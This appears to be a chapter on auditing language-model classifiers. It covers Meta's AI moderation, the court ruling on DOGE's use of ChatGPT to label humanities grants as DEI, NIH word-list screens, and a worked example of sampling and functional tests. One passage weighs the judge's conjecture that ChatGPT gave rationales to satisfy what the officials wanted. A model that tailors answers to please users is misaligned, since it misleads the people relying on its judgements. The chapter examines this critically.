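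Some researchers hope that a model playing a local person could stand in for local annotators. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes having a model judge posts about Muslims once as a Muslim and once as a Catholic. But *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) found that labels from such roles match those of the corresponding people inconsistently. On a set of posts about Brexit, the labels from a "male Muslim migrant" role resembled those of two annotators with a Western background. The set had only six annotators, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with GPT-4's failure to benefit from country names. As with political roles, if a role changes the model's answer, that doesn't show that the model has adopted the judgement of real people.

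### Local judgement or one standard

Whether GPT-4's 6-point gap counts as bias depends on what a classifier is supposed to do. On one view, it should follow the judgement of the people who read and write the posts, so the gap is a bias against Singaporeans and the remedy is to train or adjust the system with their labels. Santy and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in judgement risks imposing Western standards on everyone else. Their example is "presstitute", an insult for journalists in India that a toxicity classifier built around American English may not detect.

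It is hard to decide whose judgement should represent a country. One CREHate post complains that Malays are "holier than thou". The Australian and British panels called it hateful, but the Singaporean panel didn't. Malays are a minority in Singapore and most are Muslim, but only about 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim. Following local judgement may therefore mean letting a majority decide what it can say about a minority. Posts also cross borders, so the writer, the target and the readers may not share a standard.

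The other view is that one stated standard should apply everywhere. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, takes a similar position. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, ask companies to explain how they align language models with human rights standards. On this view, a gap between countries isn't bias in itself. If American labels were closer to the standard than Singaporean ones, a perfect classifier would also agree more with the American labels. The classifier would be biased if it misapplied the standard more often to posts from one country or in one language.

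But people still have to interpret a global standard. CREHate's annotators all had the same definition and still disagreed, although their instructions invited disagreement. If everyone who writes the reference labels comes from one country, the labels may reflect that country's judgement rather than a global standard.

The two views agree more often than they seem to. A classifier that misses the slur for Aboriginal Australians fails by both Australian judgement and any general rule against racial abuse. The views conflict on posts that everyone understands but not everyone judges the same way, such as the complaint about Malays.

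### Meta's move to AI moderation

These choices now affect Facebook and Instagram users around the world. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Meta said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional code words and slang. People would still make the most complex decisions, such as decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

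Most of the early results in the announcement concerned scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. Success at detecting fake shopping sites is not much evidence that a model can recognize sarcasm in Bangla, and the announcement gave no error rates by language.

By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, adds that Meta aimed to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so they may repeat those reviewers' mistakes.

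On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published an article by Aisha Down about several Meta employees' concerns. In a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), the employees described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. They also said that Meta's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It also said that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms.

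Both accounts could be true, because overall accuracy can improve while accuracy in one language falls. Suppose human reviewers judge 9,000 English posts and 1,000 Bangla posts and get 10% wrong in each language, for a total of 1,000 mistakes. An AI system that makes 720 mistakes in English and 150 in Bangla makes 870 in total, which is 13% fewer than the reviewers, even though it makes 50% more in Bangla.

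The number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions a system makes. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to one employee, automated systems can make mistakes at a greater scale because they work faster than people. A system with an error rate 13% lower than that of human moderators would still make 74% more mistakes if it made twice as many decisions.

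The employees are anonymous and gave impressions rather than measurements, so their account doesn't show how common the errors are. Meta's percentages are also inconclusive without the underlying error rates, the languages tested and the source of the reference labels. If past reviewers' decisions also served as the correct answers, the models would score higher by repeating those reviewers' misunderstandings.

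Users in countries where moderation has failed before have the most to lose from such errors. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by the Association for Progressive Communications, argues that weaker moderation in the Global South can threaten public safety, because online abuse there has led to persecution offline. It also acknowledges that the older system was understaffed and inconsistent. Human moderation therefore did not set a high standard in those countries, and better AI could plausibly help. In March, Aswad and colleagues named better moderation in languages with little training data as a possible benefit, but urged Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

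The Oversight Board opened an inquiry into moderation with language models on October 1, 2026. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board describes the inquiry as research that will lead to guidance for all companies, not as an investigation of Meta. It asked for public comments on languages with little training data, on when to send posts to human reviewers, and on how to test and audit these systems. The Board will also use early, confidential access to Meta's own system. This could let it check Meta's claims more closely than outside researchers can, but the confidentiality may limit what it publishes.

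## ChatGPT and the humanities grants cancelled in 2025

In spring 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to help decide which grants to cancel from those the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded to scholars, museums and archives. The NEH is a federal agency that supports work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In the first days of April, more than 1,400 grant holders received termination notices for grants worth over $100 million in total.

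Some of the grant holders and four organizations of scholars and writers sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon ruled on May 7, 2026 that the terminations were unlawful. The opinion quotes the prompt, many of ChatGPT's answers and the testimony of the people who used them, so readers can trace the use of a zero-shot classifier from the wording of the prompt to the resulting decisions.

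### From staff ratings to termination notices

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end programs and grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but the review did not itself cancel any grants.

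On March 12, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created that January. Neither man had ever administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of words called "Detection Codes", including "diversity", "equality", "tribal", "immigrants", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". None of the terms quoted in the opinion names a majority group. Fox's spreadsheet had categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". One of the "craziest" was a virtual reality project about Native American sites in the Southwest.

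A word search like this is crude because it ignores how a word is used. "Citizenship" would match a study of citizenship in ancient Rome, and "native" would match a history of native plants.

Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". The court exhibits listed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organizations that sued, include a spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answers for 1,162 grants. The prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Its instructions were to respond factually in under 120 characters, start with "Yes." or "No.", add a brief explanation, and avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

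The prompt didn't define DEI, and Fox admitted being unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The model received only the short descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh didn't read the applications either.

Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, whenever the staff had flagged a grant as at risk of promoting DEI, Fox marked it as simply involving DEI. That apparently erased the difference between weak and strong connections to DEI.

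Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the lists but did not learn that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On April 1, he asked Fox to spare grants whose rationales made clear that they had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices and sent them under McDonald's name.

### How many grants got a "Yes"

About 1,477 grants were on DOGE's lists "to cancel", whatever the reason. Of the grants DOGE terminated, 1,057 had a DEI label, which could come from either the staff ratings or ChatGPT. Both figures are easy to mistake for the number of "Yes" answers ChatGPT gave.

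McMahon doesn't give a separate count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers, so the exact number has to come from the spreadsheet of answers. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep. If every "Yes" therefore led to a DEI label and a cancellation, ChatGPT gave at most 1,057 of them, or 91% of its 1,162 answers. It gave at least several hundred, because McMahon found hundreds of rationales that rested solely on a project's connection with a particular race, gender or other protected trait.

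The totals also suggest that a "No" did little to protect a grant. About 420 grants (1,477 minus 1,057) were due to lose their funding without a DEI label, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. That means roughly nine in ten unlabelled grants were cancelled, though this is an estimate because the counts come from different lists. Adam Wolfson, another senior official at the agency, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were looking for anything that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

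So a more accurate classifier might have saved very few grants. It would have changed the stated reason for many cancellations, but the outcome would have changed only if officials had also accepted "No" as a reason to keep a grant.

### The projects that ChatGPT labelled as DEI

The table gives eight of the projects to which ChatGPT answered "Yes". The last column is an interpretation of the quoted descriptions and answers.

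| Project | Reason for the label | Possible marker |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses | Insight into Jewish thought | "Jewish" |
| American women in Paris from the 1890s to 1968 | Apparently the focus on women (McMahon's inference) | "women" |
| China's persecution of the Uyghurs | Apparently the focus on an ethnic and religious group (McMahon's inference) | "Uyghur" |
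| A whaling museum's new pavilion | An "inclusive and impactful experience" | "inclusive", from the museum's own description |
| Digitizing flap books, which have movable paper parts | "Inclusivity in digitization efforts" | None in the quoted description |
| Preserving radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" | Perhaps the historical subject |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | A contribution to understanding Roman history and law | None |
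| How the plastics industry changed city building and waste rules | The industry's influence on city officials | None |

The projects in the first three rows are about groups that people often discuss in connection with diversity. In the whaling example, the description contains a word from the name of the category, but the museum used it to describe a good visit. In the flap book example, as far as the quotations show, "inclusivity" came from ChatGPT's answer and not from the description.

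The plastics study is the hardest to explain. Its description doesn't mention any social group or inclusion. The closest it comes to a marker is a phrase about "shifting power dynamics", which also appears in writing about inequality, but ChatGPT's rationale doesn't mention that phrase. The rationale summarizes the project accurately and ends with "#DEI" without giving any connection to diversity.

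These examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, because McMahon chose them to support legal points and they are a small fraction of the 1,162 answers. McMahon also wrote little about the "No" answers, so the opinion doesn't show how many grants ChatGPT missed, however a miss is defined. Estimating either rate would have required a random sample of both kinds of answer.

### The effect of "at all"

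Fox set a very low threshold by asking ChatGPT only whether a project related to DEI "at all". Trump had ordered agencies to terminate DEI programs and grants, and to identify organizations that had received money "to provide or advance" them. The staff had likewise rated how far a grant promoted DEI. A history of a racist massacre would meet Fox's test because it relates to racial equality, even though it doesn't provide or advance a diversity program.

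In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 grants pay for diversity programs, 350 pay for other work but concern a minority, women or some form of inclusion, and 600 have no such connection. A model that answered Fox's question correctly for every grant would answer "Yes" to 400 of them. For an official who wants to find diversity programs, 350 of those correct answers would be false positives.

Suppose the model also wrongly answers "Yes" for 60 of the 600 unrelated grants. The official then has 410 false positives among 950 grants, a false positive rate of 43%. Only 60 of them, about 15%, are the model's errors, and the other 350 result from the question it was asked.

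ChatGPT labelled a plan to digitize African American newspapers as DEI because the plan would preserve "underrepresented voices", which is a defensible answer to the question Fox asked. Its answer about the plastics study is harder to defend, even with "at all" in the prompt.

The prompt also allowed only two answers, so a description with a faint or uncertain connection had to go into the same category as either a diversity training program or a project with no connection at all.

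### An undefined category

Whether an answer is wrong also depends on how DEI is defined, and McMahon cites two dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines it as a set of values, policies and practices for making a group's culture fair and inclusive, which fits a hiring policy better than a history book. Cambridge defines it as the idea that all people should have equal rights and treatment, which could cover much of the history of civil rights.

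Fox had a third meaning in mind. Asked how to recognize a project about a minority, Fox said it would focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. ChatGPT labelled it DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race", but McDonald testified that it wasn't DEI.

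The same answer was therefore correct by Fox's standard and a false positive by McDonald's standard. The error rate depends on who provides the reference labels, as it did with the household lamp, but here the two people who disagreed worked on the same review.

A written definition would probably have made the answers more consistent, as the fitted definitions did for the stronger models in the test on tobacco documents, but not necessarily fairer. If Fox had put the test of "any ethnicity, culture, gender" into the prompt, ChatGPT might have made fewer strange mistakes about plastics and flap books, but it might also have selected grants about ethnic groups and women more reliably. McMahon ruled that selecting grants in this way was unconstitutional.

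### Group names and humanities vocabulary

Two projects about veterans come close to a natural experiment in counterfactual substitution. One was a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered "Yes", saying that recognizing these veterans' contributions was in line with the principles of DEI. In the other project, veterans, active military personnel and other people in West Texas read literature about war. ChatGPT answered "No", saying that the project "focuses on veterans".

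McMahon concludes that the only relevant difference was the veterans' ethnicity. That is the most likely explanation, but the descriptions also differ in other ways. The first project set out to "recognize" people's service and contributions, language that is common in diversity statements, and the second was a reading program. A cleaner test would be to delete "Chinese American" from the first description and change nothing else.

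The names of minorities can't explain all the labels. ChatGPT also answered "Yes" to the restoration of a house from Albany's Dutch colonial period, with the explanation that it would celebrate the period's architecture and culture. McMahon notes that descriptions with general references to "history", "culture" or "identity" often received the label. Such words may well be more common in texts about diversity than in general writing, so a model could reasonably treat them as weak evidence for "Yes". But they are common throughout humanities grants, where they could bias a model toward "Yes" much as the vocabulary of tweets biased GPT-J toward "hate".

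Some applicants also had a legal reason to write about diversity. The law governing the agency calls for it to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American heritage, including the cultures of minority and tribal communities, and for the chairperson to pay particular attention to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. A search for these words will pick out applications that followed the law closely.

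The rationales themselves are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, and a language model writes its answer in order. An explanation that comes after "Yes" can't have influenced the "Yes". Once that word is on the page, the most probable continuation is some reason for it, however poor. This may be how a study of municipal waste rules ended up with a summary and a hashtag in place of an argument. (Some models work through a question in hidden text before answering, and the opinion doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT that Fox used.)

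### Did ChatGPT give the answers that Fox wanted?

McMahon suggests one more cause. It would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from Fox's repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had produced them to satisfy the demand. McMahon's only evidence for this conjecture is the poor quality of the rationales and the known tendency of chatbots to make things up.

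This explanation could be right, since models trained on human preferences can learn to favor answers that please the user. But it depends on details that the opinion doesn't give. If Fox sent many descriptions in one conversation, the earlier requests and answers could have influenced the later ones. If each description went into a new conversation, the model had only the wording of a single prompt to work from. The phrase "relate at all" does favor "Yes", but that is because it counts any connection, which is the low threshold already discussed. ChatGPT also answered "No" at least some of the time.

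A general preference for "Yes", whatever its origin, would also tend to produce poor rationales. Running the prompt with a blank description would show whether the model had such a preference. Asking whether each project is *unrelated* to DEI would show whether the model tended to agree with any question. If it classified many projects as both related and unrelated, that tendency would be a good explanation.

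McMahon describes no test of this kind, and the legal case didn't need one. To measure the model's share of the errors, someone would have to run the same descriptions through the same version of ChatGPT with and without "at all", with and without a definition, and with the group names removed. The examples in the opinion suggest that both the question and the model contributed to the errors, but they don't show how much each one did.

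Even an exact rerun might be difficult. The plastics rationale contains "this description" and the answer about West Texas contains "this initiative", the two phrases prohibited in the full prompt. The plastics rationale is also nearly 180 characters long, while the limit was 120. Either ChatGPT did not follow all of its instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt.

### Who is responsible for the labels

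In court, the government played down ChatGPT's role. Its lawyers wrote that Fox had used the model only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". The lawyers also suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT and not the government.

McMahon rejected this. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and pasted the answers word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that Fox had decided to keep after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. When lawyers questioned Fox about particular labels, Fox defended them, saying for example that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned marginalized female voices.

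The opinion treats the labels as the government's own for constitutional purposes because the government adopted them in its official actions. McMahon compares the argument about ChatGPT to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the chatbot.

This seems right for reasons beyond constitutional law. Nobody at DOGE needed to understand how ChatGPT worked to notice that a study of building codes had nothing to do with diversity. The rationales were in the spreadsheet, next to the descriptions. McDonald, who didn't know where the rationales came from, saw in April that some of them gave no ground for cancelling a grant, but had no power to correct the errors.

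The ruling rests on three main grounds:

- The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because DOGE penalized projects for views that it associated with DEI. DOGE also penalized them for their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria.
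- DOGE had no legal authority to choose which of the agency's grants to terminate.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. The order doesn't require immediate payment.

The government argued that a new administration could set its own priorities, cut waste and decline to subsidize particular subjects. McMahon accepted that it could set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had made diversity relevant to the agency's work, and DOGE had cancelled existing grants without assessing their merit.

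None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT's accuracy. McMahon writes that it "did not matter" whether a DEI label was correct, because the injury came from using the label to cancel grants. The absurd examples show a careless process, but the Colfax Massacre documentary is more important legally because ChatGPT's label matched what Fox was looking for.

Which court should hear the case may be more open to dispute than anything about ChatGPT. The government argued that the case was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had accepted much of that argument for other cancelled grants. McMahon said those cases were different because they were based on a law about agency procedure, while the claims here were based on the Constitution and on limits on DOGE's authority. A higher court could reject that distinction without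 deciding who is responsible for a model's labels.

### Word lists at the science agencies

Other screens of research grants used fixed lists of words. In October 2024, the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, whose senior Republican was Ted Cruz, published a list of 699 terms in a report on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In December 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began screening applications with software that reportedly looks for at least 235 terms.

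Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, found that the share of new NIH awards with at least one of the 235 terms rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. At the NSF, the share was 38.4% in 2023 and 2024. Much of the NIH increase came from the same researchers using more of these words over time. Xie and colleagues suggest that many of the terms indicate when a researcher wrote a proposal more than what kind of research it contains. Anyone who screened grants for these terms would then mistake a change in writing habits for a change in science.

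According to a lawsuit filed in September 2026, NIH built its screen from words that appeared frequently in the grants terminated in 2025. If so, the screen is based on those earlier decisions, including any mistaken ones. The frequent words also may not distinguish those grants from others. For example, "patients" must be common in terminated medical grants, but it is common in other medical grants too.

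Matching words against a list also doesn't distinguish one sense of a word from another. Human editing in 2025 provides an unusual comparison. That March, NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from awards that didn't support DEI activities. Unlike Fox's prompt, this instruction distinguished a project's purpose from its vocabulary. Xie and colleagues compared the summaries of continuing projects before and after the instruction. Of 5,461 summaries that had contained a term from the later list of 235, 39.7% no longer contained any, compared with 0.08% the previous year.

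The terms disappeared from 2.4% of summaries in which the only match was incidental, as in "a minority of cells", compared with 40.6% of those in which a term had its intended sense. The editors were evidently reading the sentences, since a program that searches for "minority" would have flagged both kinds.

The edits then caused errors in another classifier. NIH uses software to sort its awards by their text into more than 300 spending categories, one of which covers research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Among continuing projects in that category, 99.4% of those with an unchanged summary stayed in it the next year. Only 15.7% of those whose summary no longer named a racial or ethnic group stayed in it, although they kept their funding.

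Reviewers judged that 42 of a random sample of 50 projects that had lost the category along with the group's name had met its definition before the edit. In most of these cases the software read its input correctly. Reviewers also compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped the name, and found that 49 had also changed a stated aim or another element of the study concerning the group. Some projects may have changed direction, while others may have continued as before under a more cautious description. The edited text doesn't show which, so a fall in the official total for minority health research doesn't prove that the research declined by that much.

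Word lists don't explain every decision in 2025. Of the NIH awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 46.7% were terminated at some point, compared with 4.8% of awards in general, though many of them may since have been reinstated. After adjusting for the number of listed terms, the NIH institute and the type of award, Xie and colleagues still found a difference of 37.8 percentage points. For awards that named Black populations, the adjusted difference was close to zero. They interpret this as a sign that awards were targeted for the population they named and not just for their vocabulary, in which case rewording a summary would have done little to protect projects on sexual and gender minorities.

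### Asking for a project's main emphasis

A model can classify a text without treating every mention of a subject as decisive. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to classify education projects that the NSF had funded between 1990 and 2020 as mainly theoretical, mainly practical or a balance of the two. These categories were unrelated to DEI.

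The instructions defined all three categories and told the model to judge the main emphasis of each abstract. A project counted as practical if it focused on topics such as teaching methods or program development, and as balanced only if it explicitly combined theory with practical use. Gao and colleagues then excluded or reviewed low-confidence labels.

Gao and colleagues' definitions differ most clearly from the NEH prompt when a project touches on two subjects. An abstract about a new theory of learning might mention classrooms several times, but it would still count as theoretical under their definitions if the theory was the main point. If the question had been whether the project related "at all" to teaching practice, the answer would have been "Yes", as it would for almost any project in education.

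A similar question for the NEH grants might have been whether a project's main purpose was to run or promote a diversity program. The plastics study, the Roman laws, the flap books and most of the historical research about minorities should then have received a "No". Gao and colleagues' design makes a wrong label easier to identify, because a reader can compare the abstract with a written rule. Fox's prompt contained no such rule, so McDonald could point only to the word "DEI" and the rationale ChatGPT had written to accompany it. Gao and colleagues' design doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, however, because a model can misapply a good definition, and its stated confidence can be a poor guide to its errors.

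## Designing an audit: a worked example

This invented example shows how an audit can measure the kind of error rates that remain unknown for the humanities grants. A research team wants to know what share of posts on a local discussion site are about religion. The team asks a chat model "Is this post about religion?" for each of 10,000 posts, and the model flags 1,200 of them, or 12%. The team must then check whether 12% is right, and whether the model misses religious posts from some communities more often than from others.

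### The definition and the coders

The team writes down what counts as religious before looking at any of the model's answers. Otherwise people tend to adjust the category to fit what the model found. The definition might be:

*A post is about religion if it describes, expresses or discusses something that the people involved treat as sacred or devotional, at home or in public. A religious word in a name, an exclamation or a figure of speech does not count.*

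This definition includes the household lamp and excludes roadworks on Church Street, but it needs extra rules for borderline posts, such as those about Christmas shopping or yoga classes. The team lists the words that make a post explicit, such as "church", "mosque" and "prayer". A religious post with none of these words counts as implicit. People disagree about which words are conventional, so the team has to write the list before coding starts.

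The people who label the sample, called coders, should between them know the traditions common on the site. Two coders read each post and a third settles disagreements. The coders see flagged and unflagged posts in mixed order, without the model's labels, which might influence them. Disputed posts stay in the sample, because dropping them would probably remove many of the implicit posts that the audit is meant to find. It would also make the labels look more reliable. The team can report the results twice, once counting disputed posts as religious and once as not religious.

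### Sampling flagged and unflagged posts

The coders read 200 of the flagged posts and 400 of the others, all chosen at random:

| | Posts in the collection | Posts coded | Religious, explicit | Religious, implicit | Not religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 200 | 150 | 20 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8,800 | 400 | 2 | 18 | 380 |

Each coded post stands for several others. A flagged post stands for 1,200 ÷ 200, or 6, and an unflagged one for 8,800 ÷ 400, or 22. Multiplying the counts by these weights gives estimates for the whole collection:

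| | Religious, explicit | Religious, implicit | All religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 120 | 1,020 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 396 | 440 | 8,360 |
| Recall | 95% | 23% | 70% | |

The model found 1,020 of about 1,460 religious posts, so its recall is about 70%. It found nearly all the explicit posts but fewer than a quarter of the implicit ones. The share of religious posts is 14.6%, while the model's estimate is 12%. The estimate is this close only because 180 false positives offset part of the 440 misses.

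A team that checked only the flagged posts would have found that 85% of them were religious. Subtracting the false positives would then have lowered the estimate from 12% to 10.2%, which is further from 14.6%. The team could not have learned from the flagged posts how many religious posts the model missed.

The choice of coders also affects the result. Suppose coders who knew only Christian practice had recognized 8 of the 18 implicit posts in the unflagged sample. The audit would have found 10 misses instead of 20. Those 10 scale up to 220, so the estimated recall would have been 82%. Each post in the unflagged sample represents 22 posts, so a single coding mistake there changes the estimated number of misses by 22.

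### How many posts to code

The 440 missed posts are an estimate from only 20 posts in the sample. The usual approximation for the margin of error is:

*95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share found in the sample and n is the number of posts coded*

With 20 misses in 400 posts, p is 0.05 and the margin is about 2.1 percentage points. The true share of misses among unflagged posts is probably between 2.9% and 7.1%, or roughly 250 to 630 posts. Allowing for the uncertainty in both samples, overall recall is between about 60% and 78%. Recall is between 84% and 99% for explicit posts and between 14% and 36% for implicit ones. The last two ranges are wide but far apart, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large difference.

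The share of religious posts in the collection is between 12.6% and 16.6%, so the model's 12% is probably too low. Coding 600 posts drawn at random from the whole collection would have given a wider range, and matching the precision of the two separate samples would take about 1,230. The two samples are more precise because the model's labels already separate most of the religious posts from the rest.

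Rare misses need much larger samples. To estimate their number to within 20% either way, the team would need:

*n = (1.96 ÷ 0.20)² × (1 − p) ÷ p*

The required sample is about 1,800 posts if 5% of unflagged posts are misses, 9,500 if 1% are, and 96,000 if 0.1% are. (The formula assumes a collection much larger than the sample.) If a sample of n unflagged posts contains no misses, the upper limit on the share of unflagged posts that are misses is roughly 3 ÷ n. An auditor who found none in 400 posts could therefore rule out only a rate above 0.75%, which here would be 66 missed posts.

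The team can make better use of the coders' time by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the coders suggest words such as "lamp", "ancestors" and "sunset", and 800 of the unflagged posts contain at least one of them. The team codes 200 of these and 200 of the other 8,000. If 320 of the 440 misses are in the smaller group, the margin of error falls from about 190 posts to about 145. The improvement is modest because the other 120 misses are spread thinly across 8,000 posts. The team can't skip those posts, though, because the audit would then find only the kinds of misses the coders had already thought of.

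### Functional tests

The sample shows that the model misses implicit posts, but 18 examples are too few to show which kinds it misses or why. To find out, the team can write its own functional tests, which are small sets of cases that each check one ability. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies this method, borrowed from software engineering, to hate speech classifiers.

The researchers drew up a list of 59 abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 to test. Eighteen of the tests cover types of hateful expression, and 11 cover harmless posts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". They excluded humor because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful. Five people checked every case, and the researchers dropped any case where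 fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with other cases from the same templates. This left 3,728 cases.

Perspective scored 76.6% overall in December 2020, but its scores on individual tests ranged from 3.8% to 100%. It recognized 98.6% of explicit expressions of strong dislike, but it correctly treated as non-hateful only 28.4% of reclaimed slurs and 15.6% of posts that quoted hate to condemn it. Its lowest score, 3.8%, was on negated hate such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

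For the invented audit, the team writes 50 cases for each of seven tests:

| What the cases contain | Example | Correct label | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worship, with its usual word | "We're going to the mosque after work" | Religious | 49 |
| A religious word in a name | "Roadworks on Church Street until Friday" | Not religious | 44 |
| A religious word as a figure of speech | "She follows that team religiously" | Not religious | 47 |
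| Household devotion without the usual words | "Grandma lit the lamp by the photographs and we all stood quietly" | Religious | 12 |
| The same objects without devotion | "I moved the lamp by the photographs because that corner is dark" | Not religious | 48 |
| A religious fast without the usual words | "Nothing to eat or drink until sunset, day twelve" | Religious | 41 |
| Going without food for another reason | "Nothing to eat or drink until my blood test" | Not religious | 46 |

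The model does fairly well on fasting, so it can recognize some implicit expressions. It flags 12 of the 50 posts about devotions with a lamp and 2 of the 50 about furniture, so it can tell the two apart a little but misses most of the devotions. Perhaps its training text describes Ramadan more often than devotions with lamps and photographs.

These scores don't estimate recall for the collection, because the team chose how many cases of each kind to write. Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. As Röttger and colleagues point out, a good score shows only the absence of one particular weakness. Perspective caught 85% of the implicit derogation cases in HateCheck, yet it missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences in the 2024 audit. The HateCheck cases are short and name the group they attack, which probably made them easier to detect.

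Translating tests can also leave gaps. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the tests to ten languages but had to drop reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. Similarly, a team testing for religious bias would do better to have people from each tradition write cases than to replace "church" with "temple" in the same sentences.

### Taking out the marker

The functional tests suggest that the model depends on conventional words. To test this, the team takes 100 explicit posts and rewrites each one without its conventional word while keeping the meaning. For example, "My brother lit a candle for Dad at church" becomes "My brother lit a candle for Dad where we go every Sunday". The team rejects an earlier version, "where we worship every Sunday", because "worship" is also on its list. Coders who haven't seen the originals then check whether the edited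 posts are still clearly about religion. The team removes any that aren't, because a changed label would then be correct.

*marker effect = share flagged with the word − share flagged without it*

Suppose the model flags 95 of the original posts and 40 of the edited ones, a marker effect of 55 percentage points. Some labels might change after any edit, so the team also makes a neutral change to each original, such as replacing "brother" with "cousin". If the model still flags 92 of these neutrally edited posts, editing alone accounts for only about 3 of the 55 points.

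These pairs keep a post's subject the same and change only how explicitly it is named, unlike identity-term swaps, which change the group the post is about. The dialect pairs in matched-guise probing also keep the subject the same. For longer posts, SHAP can help identify which words to remove.

The reverse edit tests for false positives. The team adds a religious word that doesn't change the subject, so "I left my umbrella in the café" becomes "I left my umbrella in the café on Church Street". If the model flags many of the new versions, the word alone is enough to trigger the label.

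### Rewording the prompt

The misses could also come from the wording of the prompt. When asked "Is this post about religion?", the model may count only organized religion, even if it can identify what the lamp is for. The team first repeats the original prompt to see how many labels change by chance, and runs it on blank inputs to estimate the label prior. The team then adds the written definition, including the words "at home or in public", to the prompt and has the model relabel the 600 coded posts.

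Suppose the new prompt keeps all the old flags, catches 11 of the 18 implicit misses and wrongly flags 6 of the 380 unflagged posts that aren't religious. Each of these posts represents 22 in the collection, so the prompt would find about 242 more religious posts and add 132 false positives. Recall would rise from 70% to 86%, while the share of flagged posts that are religious would fall from 85% to 80%. This would mean that the model could already connect many of the practices with religion but didn't count them as religious under the original question. If no wording recovered the misses, the model might lack the association, and the team would have to try labelled examples or another model.

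The team should confirm the improvement on newly coded posts, because a prompt adjusted to fit 18 known misses will usually do better on those 18 than on others. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) adds that comparing a few prompts identifies only the best of a small, arbitrary set.

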